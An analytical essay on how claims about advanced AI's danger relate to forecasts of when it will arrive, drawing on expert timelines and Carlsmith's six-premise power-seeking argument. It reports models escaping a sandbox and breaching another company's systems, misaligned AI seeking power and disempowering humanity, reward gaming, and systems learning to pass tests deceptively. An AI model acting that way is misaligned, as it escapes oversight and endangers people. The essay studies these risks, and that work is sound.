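# Whether claims that advanced AI is dangerous depend on claims about when it will arrive

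## Two claims that are often confused

Arguments about the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) combine claims about what very capable AI would do with claims about when it will exist. A listener can easily take "AI will destroy us by 2030" and "AI of this kind would destroy us if built" for the same opinion. The first is true only if someone builds an AI capable of destroying humanity and the AI does so, both by 2030. The second is a conditional that mentions no year, and it could be true even if nobody ever built such a system.

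An arrival claim is about when AI of a stated level of ability will exist. A danger claim is about what such AI would do, or how likely it would be to cause catastrophe, if someone built it. The prediction "AI will destroy us by 2030" contains one of each, and it is false if either is false. If engineers build the AI in 2036 and it destroys humanity in 2037, the prediction was wrong but the danger claim was right. If they build it in 2028 and it does no harm, the prediction and the danger claim were both wrong.

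People already make this distinction for other hazards. Astronomers are confident that an asteroid ten kilometres across would devastate life on Earth if it struck. They also know of no asteroid of that size on course to strike this century, but that does not cast doubt on how destructive an impact would be.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions differ, which matters a lot when people predict when AGI will arrive. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People usually think of it as a later stage than AGI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the laboratory Google DeepMind, lists four pathways from AGI to ASI: larger models and more data, shifts to new technological paradigms, better coordination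 among AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

A paradigm is the basic method engineers use to build an AI system. The current one is the large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text from enormous amounts of it and is then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. AGI might come from this paradigm or from one that nobody has invented yet.

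Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. Most disasters are not existential. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would be terrible, but the country would recover. But a future in which people survive comfortably and can never again decide anything important would be existential.

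### Why some researchers expect danger and others do not

The case for danger begins with capable agents. Companies are building systems that pursue goals over many steps, and a good enough one would plan, program and persuade better than people do. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training, and then test the result in the situations they thought of, so the system may end up pursuing something they did not intend. Power is useful for most goals. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help a system cure a disease or win at chess, and it could do neither if people switched it off. A misaligned system more capable than its opponents might therefore take control and keep it. Some evidence bears on the early steps of this argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment,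 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The incident is evidence that agents can cross the limits set for them, though it fell far short of an attempt to gain lasting power.

Researchers who do not expect catastrophe reject one or another of these steps. Some hold that a very capable system need not have ambitions, and that today's models mostly do the task they are given and stop. Others expect weaker systems to fail first in visible and survivable ways, so that engineers can correct the faults before the stakes are high, much as they did with aircraft. Still others doubt that intelligence by itself would give a program power over armies, factories and courts. A separate group doubts that AGI is coming at all. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews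 on AI safety, describes researchers associated with the label "AI ethics" who favour regulation but think that others have overstated the speed of progress, and who have often dismissed AGI as science fiction or as a scam that draws attention away from present harms. This last objection is to the claim that AGI will arrive, so a person can hold it and still agree that superintelligence would be dangerous if it existed. Similarly, an enthusiast for faster development can expect AGI within a few years and think the danger is imaginary.

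### How far arrival estimates differ

In late 2026, published views on the arrival of AGI range from "it is already here" to the middle of the century or later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is at the early end. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Franzen quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but Brockman did not base his claim on that definition. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), took these remarks as a sign that the word had become a marketing term. It is hard to see what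 observation could refute a claim about when AGI arrives if the term is used this loosely.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, disagreed. He told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI and that he thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, according to a summary of the interview by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 2026). So the two men disagree about what the model can do as well as about what counts as AGI.

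Legg's own forecast is for what he calls minimal AGI. The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. Legg expected full AGI three to six years later. It would cover the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence is the stage after that. Under his proposed test for AGI, a system must pass every typical human cognitive task, and teams of people with full access to its workings must then search for months without finding a weak point. In September 2026 Legg still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent.

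Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, converts to roughly 2028 or 2029. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His estimate has shortened quickly. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), another Chinese report, says that in April 2026 he called AGI within five years very likely, and that two months later he estimated three to five years, though Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

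Legg and Hassabis both name a time close to 2028, but for different milestones. Hassabis's milestone is nearer to what Legg calls full AGI than to what Legg calls minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval of three to six years would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Legg therefore seems more cautious than Hassabis about the harder milestone, by a few years.

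The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), obtained much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

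The institute asked for both years on the assumption that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. It had first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80 percent in both groups. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, which become 20 and 60 percent without it. Such an expert's estimate would therefore pass 50 percent sometime between 2050 and 2065. It is also somewhat unclear what the panellists had in mind, because a footnote in the institute's post defines the system by "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile.

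### Different dates for different systems

Part of the gap of about twenty years between Hassabis and the panel comes from their different milestones. A system might do whatever an ordinary person can do at a desk, but perform worse than the best tenth of tax lawyers and cost ten times as much as they do. Legg would probably count it as minimal AGI, but it would fail the institute's definition on both performance and cost. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, uses a still narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could exist years before one that outperforms professionals in every desk job.

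The rest of the gap is real disagreement about the pace of progress, and the panel's record gives some reason to suspect that its dates are too late. The institute also asked about a benchmark from METR, which measures how long a software task, in human working time, an AI model can complete. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks at a success rate of 80 percent by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. It is unclear how far this should move the 2050 date, because software tasks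 are only one part of a milestone that covers every non-physical profession and includes a limit on price.

A claim about when AI will arrive and a claim about its danger must concern the same system before anyone can compare them or combine them into a prediction, so the milestones matter more than the exact years. Someone who hears that there is an even chance of AGI by 2028, and that superintelligence would kill everyone, might conclude that there is an even chance of everyone being dead by 2028. But the first claim was about a system that matches a typical person at typical tasks, while the second was about one far beyond the best experts. The conclusion requires a further claim about takeoff speed, which is how long it takes to get from one to the other. Similarly, a reader who sees the panel's 2050 date and concludes that the danger is a generation away has assumed that AI becomes dangerous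 only when it can outdo professionals in every desk job. Far less capability might be enough. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, which means, as Fried explained, that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI made that judgement while others were still arguing over whether Astra was AGI.

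Even when a claim about danger and a claim about timing concern the same system, how much the date matters to the danger remains open. Many who warn of catastrophe say their case does not depend on the date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Obsolete's article that it "isn't about imminence", and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it, think the outcome is easier to predict than the year. Yet the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish, interviewed for the same article when AGI had come to look further off, said "Thank God we have more time", which makes sense only if later arrival is safer. AI differs from the asteroid in this respect. An asteroid's harm depends on its mass and speed, which are the same whenever it strikes, but people who build AI in 2050 may use different methods and know more about alignment than those who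 build it in 2028.

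## What it means for the two claims to be independent

People who say that the danger of AI does not depend on when it arrives may mean any of four things. The claims about danger and timing are logically independent if neither follows from the other. They are probabilistically independent if the risk is equally high whichever year AI arrives, causally independent if changing the date would not change the danger, and practically independent if the date makes no difference to what anyone should do now. Logical independence is easy to establish, but it implies none of the others.

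### Logical independence

Two claims are logically independent if neither entails the other or the other's denial. One claim entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. "Maria is in Paris" entails "Maria is in France", so they are not independent. "Maria is in Paris" and "Maria is tired" are independent, because she could be both, neither, or either one alone. The same four combinations are possible for the arrival claim, that superintelligence will exist within about ten years, and the danger claim, that it would probably cause an existential catastrophe if someone built it. People hold views close to each of the four.

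Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, expects advanced AI soon and thinks it is dangerous. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* he told a US Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 percent chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, and would have to rely on the AIs' own explanations to understand what was happening. In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an even shorter timeline, warning that AIs could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

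The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest to the view that advanced AI is near and safe. Since 1999 he has predicted that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he discusses the dangers, but he expects people to merge with AI and benefit enormously.

An AI researcher who posted *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* in 2024 took the opposite view on both points. The researcher accepted the core argument that competent, misaligned agents could end up controlling the future and called the risk "absolutely real", but thought it unlikely to materialise "in the foreseeable future". One reader reasonably asked whether that meant 3 years, 100 or 1,000, since nobody can check a claim about arrival without a number.

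Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, thinks that human-level AI is further off than the leading laboratories expect, and that it need not be dangerous. Russell quotes him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* as saying that AIs will have no destructive emotions, such as an instinct for self-preservation, unless people build them in. LeCun often gives a rough estimate of about twenty years until human-level AI arrives, according to a reader's comment on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a 2026 post by the philosopher Richard Chappell.

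None of the four views contradicts itself, though the fact that people hold them does not prove this, since people sometimes contradict themselves. Engineers might build superintelligence in 2030 and find that it does what they ask, or build it in 2090 and lose control of it within a week. Because both cases are possible, early arrival does not entail danger and late arrival does not entail safety.

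Some public arguments overlook this independence. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent AGI was now "effectively proven wrong". Krishnan's remark is about when AGI will arrive, and one could accept it without thinking superintelligence any less dangerous. Sacks's conclusion depends on the further premise that the warnings were about how soon AGI would arrive. Russell and others reject that premise in Obsolete's article, though some people who warn of catastrophe had also predicted early dates, and they were wrong about those dates if AGI comes late.

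### How to read "if someone builds it"

The danger claim is a conditional, and it would not be independent of the claim about arrival if it were read as a material conditional, the standard conditional of elementary logic. A material conditional, "if A, then B", is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. On this reading, "if someone builds superintelligence, everyone will die" would be true if nobody ever built it. So would "if someone builds superintelligence, everyone will live happily for a thousand years". A sceptic who was certain that superintelligence would never arrive would have to accept both.

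The material reading also gives absurd probabilities. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone will ever build superintelligence, and a 10 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. The material conditional is true if nobody builds it (80 percent) or if somebody does and a catastrophe follows (2 percent), so its probability is 82 percent. If a breakthrough then raises the chance of arrival to 80 percent, the conditional's probability falls to 28 percent (20 plus 8). Progress in AI would have made the danger claim far less probable, although nobody had learned anything about how the system would behave.

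When people say that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if someone built it, they don't mean something that would be true just because nobody builds it. Similarly, "If this dam broke, the town below would flood" is a claim about the height of the water and the shape of the valley, and an engineer can't establish it by showing that the dam will hold. One better reading of the claim about superintelligence is as a conditional probability: the probability that someone builds superintelligence and it causes a catastrophe, divided by the probability that someone builds it. Suppose a breakthrough makes superintelligence more likely but no more dangerous, so that the probability that someone builds it rises from 20 to 80 percent, and the probability that someone builds it and it causes a catastrophe rises from 2 to 8 percent. The conditional probability is 10 percent both before and after.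 The rest of this discussion calls it the conditional risk.

A conditional probability is undefined if the chance of arrival is zero, because calculating it requires dividing by that chance. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will never exist can still ask what it would do, and the counterfactual reading works better for that question. On the account the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the possible situations where A is true that are otherwise most like the actual one.

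This reading implicitly assumes a date. In the situations most like ours where someone builds superintelligence, today's companies presumably build it soon, using today's methods. A person could agree that this would be a disaster and still give a low conditional risk, because they expect superintelligence to come in 2070 from engineers who understand it far better. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the ambiguity in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by explicitly limiting their central claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. The claim doesn't specify a year, but it would not apply to a machine built after a revolution in alignment.

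According to a review in Lawfare, the book does not prove its thesis because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A forecast of when that system will arrive does not answer any of them. But the answer to the third probably depends on how many years remain before it arrives, so a conditional claim that mentions no date can still be more likely to be true for some arrival dates than for others.

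### Probabilistic independence and the risk by a date

Let r(t) be the probability of catastrophe given that AI arrives in year t. Arrival and danger are probabilistically independent if r(t) is the same for every year, so that learning only the arrival date would not change one's estimate of the danger. Two claims can be logically independent, meaning that neither entails the other or rules it out, without being probabilistically independent. For example, some smokers never get lung cancer and some people who never smoked do, but smokers are many times more likely to get it.

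The function r(t) is also what connects a danger claim to a prediction such as "AI will destroy us by 2040". Let f(t) be the probability that AI first arrives in year t. Then

**Risk by year T = the sum of f(t) × r(t) over all years t up to T**

Each product is the probability that AI first arrives in a particular year and that catastrophe follows. AI can first arrive in only one year, so these events do not overlap and one can add their probabilities.

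If r(t) is 10 percent in every year, the risk by 2040 is 10 percent of the chance that AI arrives by 2040. A forecaster who puts that chance at 50 percent puts the risk by 2040 at 5 percent. If progress then slows and she lowers the chance of arrival to 20 percent, her estimate of the risk falls to 2 percent, even though she still thinks that AI would cause a catastrophe one time in ten. If she also thinks that AI is certain to arrive eventually, the total risk over all future years is still 10 percent, and the slowdown has only moved part of it beyond 2040.

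Two forecasters can give the same risk by a certain date and still disagree about how dangerous AI is. A second forecaster might give AI only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. His risk by 2040 is also 5 percent, so the two would appear to agree in a survey that collected only this number. If AI arrived in 2030, the first forecaster would put the risk at 10 percent and the second would put it at 50. Some of the best-known published estimates are risks by a date, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's for 2070, so one has to separate the chance of arrival from the chance of catastrophe before comparing these estimates.

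The formula counts each catastrophe under the year the AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2039 and destroys humanity in 2043, the formula includes that catastrophe in the risk from AI that arrives by 2040, even though humanity survives past the end of 2040. To count only catastrophes that happen by 2040, we would have to replace r(t) with the probability that AI arriving in year t causes a catastrophe before that deadline. The difference is small if catastrophe would come within months of arrival, and large if AI would take decades to push people out of power.

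The arithmetic is more complicated when r(t) varies. The table below uses invented numbers for a forecaster who thinks AI is more dangerous the earlier it arrives. She first predicts an early arrival, then changes her prediction to a late one. In both cases she assumes that AI will arrive eventually.

| AI arrives | Conditional risk | Early forecast: chance of arrival | Early forecast: chance of arrival and catastrophe | Late forecast: chance of arrival | Late forecast: chance of arrival and catastrophe |
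|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 30% | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 10% | 40% | 4% | 30% | 3% |
| 2040 or later | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 60% | 3% |
| All years | | 100% | 11.5% | 100% | 8% |

Her conditional risk over all years falls from 11.5 to 8 percent only because she has moved probability from the more dangerous years to the safer ones. Her estimate of how dangerous AI would be in each of the three periods is unchanged. So when someone answers the question "How likely is a catastrophe if AGI arrives?" with a single number, that number depends on their forecast of when it will arrive, unless they think the risk is the same in every year.

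### Causal independence

Even if r(t) falls over time, delay would make AI safer only if the date itself changes the danger. Some third fact might instead affect both the date and the danger. For example, a drop in air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm, so the barometer predicts the storm well, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm.

People who say that the date changes the danger mean that what happens in the extra years changes it. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He therefore assumes that researchers would use the time and that their work would help. If they did no work during the pause, it would change the date without improving alignment.

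The difficulty of building AI could be a third fact of the other kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two possibilities. If AGI is easy to build, it arrives in 2030, many groups can make it, some of them careless, and the risk is 30 percent. If it is hard to build, it arrives in 2050, only a few closely watched laboratories can make it, and the risk is 10 percent. Then r(2030) is 30 percent and r(2050) is 10 percent, but this doesn't mean that delaying AGI by twenty years would remove two thirds of the danger. If AGI is easy to build and a treaty holds it back until 2050, the same careless groups can make it when the treaty lapses. The risk is still 30 percent unless people have used the twenty years to prepare.

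The opposite mistake is to infer from probabilistic independence that delay would not reduce the danger. Suppose that the easy kind of AGI carries a risk of 10 percent if it arrives in 2030, and that twenty more years of alignment research would halve this to 5 percent. The hard kind is stranger and would have carried a risk of 20 percent in 2030, but it arrives only in 2050, when research has halved its risk to 10 percent. Then r(2030) and r(2050) are both 10 percent, so the arrival date gives no information about the risk, and the two are probabilistically independent. Yet twenty more years of research would halve the risk of either kind. A government therefore could not determine whether a delay was worthwhile from the conditional risks by year alone, even if they were accurate. It would also need to know why those risks differed or stayed the same from year to year.

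### Practical independence

An asteroid's danger is independent of its arrival date in the logical, probabilistic and causal senses, but the date still matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do. Governments could do little about an asteroid due next week except move people away from the impact, but engineers could try to deflect one due in fifty years.

Stuart Russell argued in October 2019 that a distant danger can be a reason to act at once. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. The latest safe starting date is the arrival date minus the lead time, which is how long it takes to prepare and carry out a solution. If deflecting the asteroid took 15 years, people could wait until 2054, but if it took 60, they should have started in 2009. Because nobody could say in advance how long the work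 would take, Russell expected that the world would begin an emergency project immediately.

He was replying to Andrew Ng, then one of the best-known sceptics about AI risk. In 2015, when Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he could not usefully work on either now. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* records the remark. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 and added that he did not object to other people starting committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to join one.

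Ng left open whether advanced AI is dangerous and argued that the possibility should not affect anyone's work yet. He said that he saw no path from the software of 2015 to anything evil, but he also told Splinter that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

That argument assumes that preparing for advanced AI would take much less time than we have before it arrives. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version of Ng's remark that states this directly: "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". The Mars comparison fits this assumption because a colony would take generations to fill up, and the settlers could track their numbers and respond as the problem grew. The argument also assumes that early work would be wasted. Ng thought that human-level AI would need very different algorithms from those of 2015. As evidence he pointed to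 translation programs, which had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did. If nobody knows what the eventual system will be like, it is hard to see what safety researchers could usefully do now.

Russell's asteroid comparison reverses both assumptions. The lead time is unknown and may be long, and useful work can begin at once, because astronomers can track the object and engineers already know the physics of pushing it aside. The second point is the weaker part of the comparison, since nobody in 2019 could examine a superintelligence. But Russell thought the fault was already visible in what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have to specify and cannot specify completely. Researchers could start to replace that model without waiting for superintelligence. He also objected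 that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

Ng's timescale of hundreds of years now looks much too long. Even 2050, the median date that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for AGI if it comes this century, is only 24 years away. His claim that early work is useless is also somewhat weaker now, because researchers can test for misalignment in systems that write software and pursue goals over many steps. The claim would be somewhat stronger again if superintelligence needed a new paradigm and little of what researchers learned from current systems applied to it.

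Within a narrower range of dates, disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive may make little difference to whether people should prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Obsolete that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should be working on it. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that when the two met to debate in November 2026, they agreed that either figure was high enough for civilisation to need a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome is likely to require a global treaty.

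Chappell tries to find the weakest claim about arrival that would still justify acting. He argues that superintelligence is a matter of time, that it has at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that it deserves urgent research and precautions. If superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction once it arrived, a 1 percent chance of arrival would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, or an expected loss of eight million lives in a population of about eight billion. An argument of this kind does not require AI to be likely to arrive soon, but it does require some claim about arrival, because it fails if the chance of superintelligence within a decade is negligible.

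One reader of Chappell's post put the chance of advanced AI arriving in any single decade at well below 1 percent without strong evidence to the contrary, and argued that language models lack abilities that AGI would need, such as working out what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. Another reader replied with a rough calculation. A 25 percent chance over the next century, spread evenly, is 2.5 percent per decade, and even a fifth of that, 0.5 percent, would be worth worrying about. The forecasting panel's answers imply a chance of about 20 percent by 2039. They concern AGI and not superintelligence, but they make a figure far below 1 percent hard to defend. The first reader also argued that safety research would not be worth funding even at 1 percent, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist and because large companies and some governments already take the risk seriously.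 This second objection does not depend on the date, and its first half repeats Ng's claim about wasted work.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim than Chappell about the danger but decline to give a date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their book's website, compares their position with the physicist Leo Szilard's. He warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. The page also notes that the median forecast for general AI on the prediction website Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and to 2033 a year later. If forecasts can move by a decade in a year, they argue, people must be able to act without knowing the date. This is a good reason not to wait for a reliable forecast. But they want action soon because AI might come soon, and their advice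 would be harder to defend if they knew that AI was three centuries away.

The date matters more once people have decided to prepare and must choose how. A six-year programme to train new alignment researchers would make sense on Erdil's view, since his median date for full automation is 2040. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, before the students would finish their second year.

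## The argument for danger, premise by premise

One way to see how far the case for danger depends on timing is to list its premises and look for dates. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, lists six premises, each with a probability, that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a similar conclusion with far more confidence and without naming a year.

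### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if the system had more computing power or if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, makes plans but is not an APS system, because it models only the Go board.

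This is a lower bar than AGI or superintelligence. Carlsmith set it low on purpose and accepted that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

All six premises begin with the words "by 2070". Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Product so far without premise 1 |
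|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 32% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 20.8% |
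| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

### Where the date enters the arithmetic

Multiplying all six probabilities gives a risk by 2070 of about 5 percent. Only the first premise is itself a claim about arrival. The other five assume that APS systems have become possible, and multiplying their probabilities gives about 7.9 percent. Halving the first probability to 32.5 percent halves the risk by 2070, to about 2.6 percent, but leaves the 7.9 percent unchanged.

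The probability of the first premise can also go up. In late 2026 it would be reasonable to put it far above 65 percent, since hacking is one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list and OpenAI has already placed a model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. But even if arrival were certain, the risk by 2070 would rise only to 7.9 percent, as long as the other probabilities stayed the same.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but gave no new figures for the separate premises. A change of mind about arrival can't explain all of that increase. He must also have come to think the systems were more dangerous, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. He had originally considered adding a percentage point or two for those catastrophes.

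The 7.9 percent is close to the conditional risk but not quite the same. The 2070 deadline applies to every premise, so the figure excludes any later catastrophe from systems that arrive before 2070. The first premise also covers only whether such systems become possible, whereas a danger claim is about what happens if someone builds them. If we treat strong incentives as a sign that someone will build them, and so drop the second premise too, the remaining four give about 9.9 percent. Both corrections raise the figure, which fits Carlsmith's comment that his numbers would be higher for a later deadline, or on the assumption that people do develop sufficiently advanced systems.

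These figures are all imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that splitting the argument into many steps might make the product artificially low, so he regrouped it into three premises and again got about 5 percent, or 7 percent without the premise about arrival.

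Carlsmith says his main arguments do not require anyone to develop the systems "within any particular period of time". He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether he was right. But he adds that the date can affect how much evidence present-day systems provide about future risks. If APS systems arrive next year, they will probably resemble the models that researchers are testing now, so researchers can learn a lot from those tests about whether APS systems will seek power. They might learn very little from the same tests about systems that arrive in 2065. A forecast of danger from distant systems therefore has less evidence behind it, but that is no reason to think the danger is smaller, because the missing evidence could have pointed either way.

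### Whether the other premises depend on the date

The multiplication uses the same values for the last five probabilities whatever year advanced AI arrives. Carlsmith's reasons for each probability show whether that is realistic.

He expects strong incentives mainly because planning is useful. Running a company, designing an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions for their likely results, so a system that can't do this is worth less to its owner. He adds that planning agents might be the cheapest systems to build with the available methods, even for tasks that don't require planning, and that planning might emerge in a sophisticated system without anyone intending it.

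The usefulness of planning depends little on the year. For this premise to become less likely over time, something else would have to accomplish what planning does. Carlsmith imagines dividing a chief executive's job among programs, with one generating plans, another predicting their effect on earnings, and a third predicting whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. No single program would then be pursuing the company's goals, although he notes that the combination might itself be an APS system. The incentives to build APS systems would also weaken if the risks, or concern for the welfare of the systems themselves, led developers to choose other designs. Companies are still building and selling agents in 2026, so if advanced AI arrives early, the premise now looks more likely than the 80 percent Carlsmith gave it. Most of the remaining doubt concerns a late arrival, by which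 time engineers may have found other ways to automate the same tasks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, makes the stronger claim that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. If that is right, no later invention could provide one without the other, and the premise would be equally likely to be true whenever advanced AI arrived.

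Time has a more obvious effect on the premise about alignment. Developers often reward an AI for something that only correlates with what they want. In one experiment, a system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure of success may not be enough. If every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the wrong place when the arrow is elsewhere. Both problems come from training methods that select systems by their results and give developers little direct control over the systems' objectives.

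Those methods could change. Carlsmith calls the task "a moving target" because new techniques create new options, and he mentions that researchers might be able to edit a neural network's objectives directly. He also remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress. This premise would become less probable only if researchers got better at shaping or checking objectives before APS systems arrive. They may not, because companies can train larger and more useful models without understanding how those models work.

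Part of the difficulty would be the same in any year, because it comes from the system's abilities rather than the state of research. For example, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and start again afterwards. When he varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to replicate fast only some of the time, so a proportion got through. Simulated evolution produced this without any planning. A system that understands its situation could work out how to pass a test whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060, unless researchers have by then found a way to check its objectives without relying on its behaviour.

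The premise about damage depends largely on people's decisions. Carlsmith doesn't expect companies to sell obviously misaligned systems, such as a cleaning robot that kills the cat, because nobody would buy them. He is more worried about systems that are very useful and seem to behave well. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, that design vaccines in a laboratory in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, people would be under strong pressure to rely on the chimpanzees, even if they suspected that the animals would take power given the chance.

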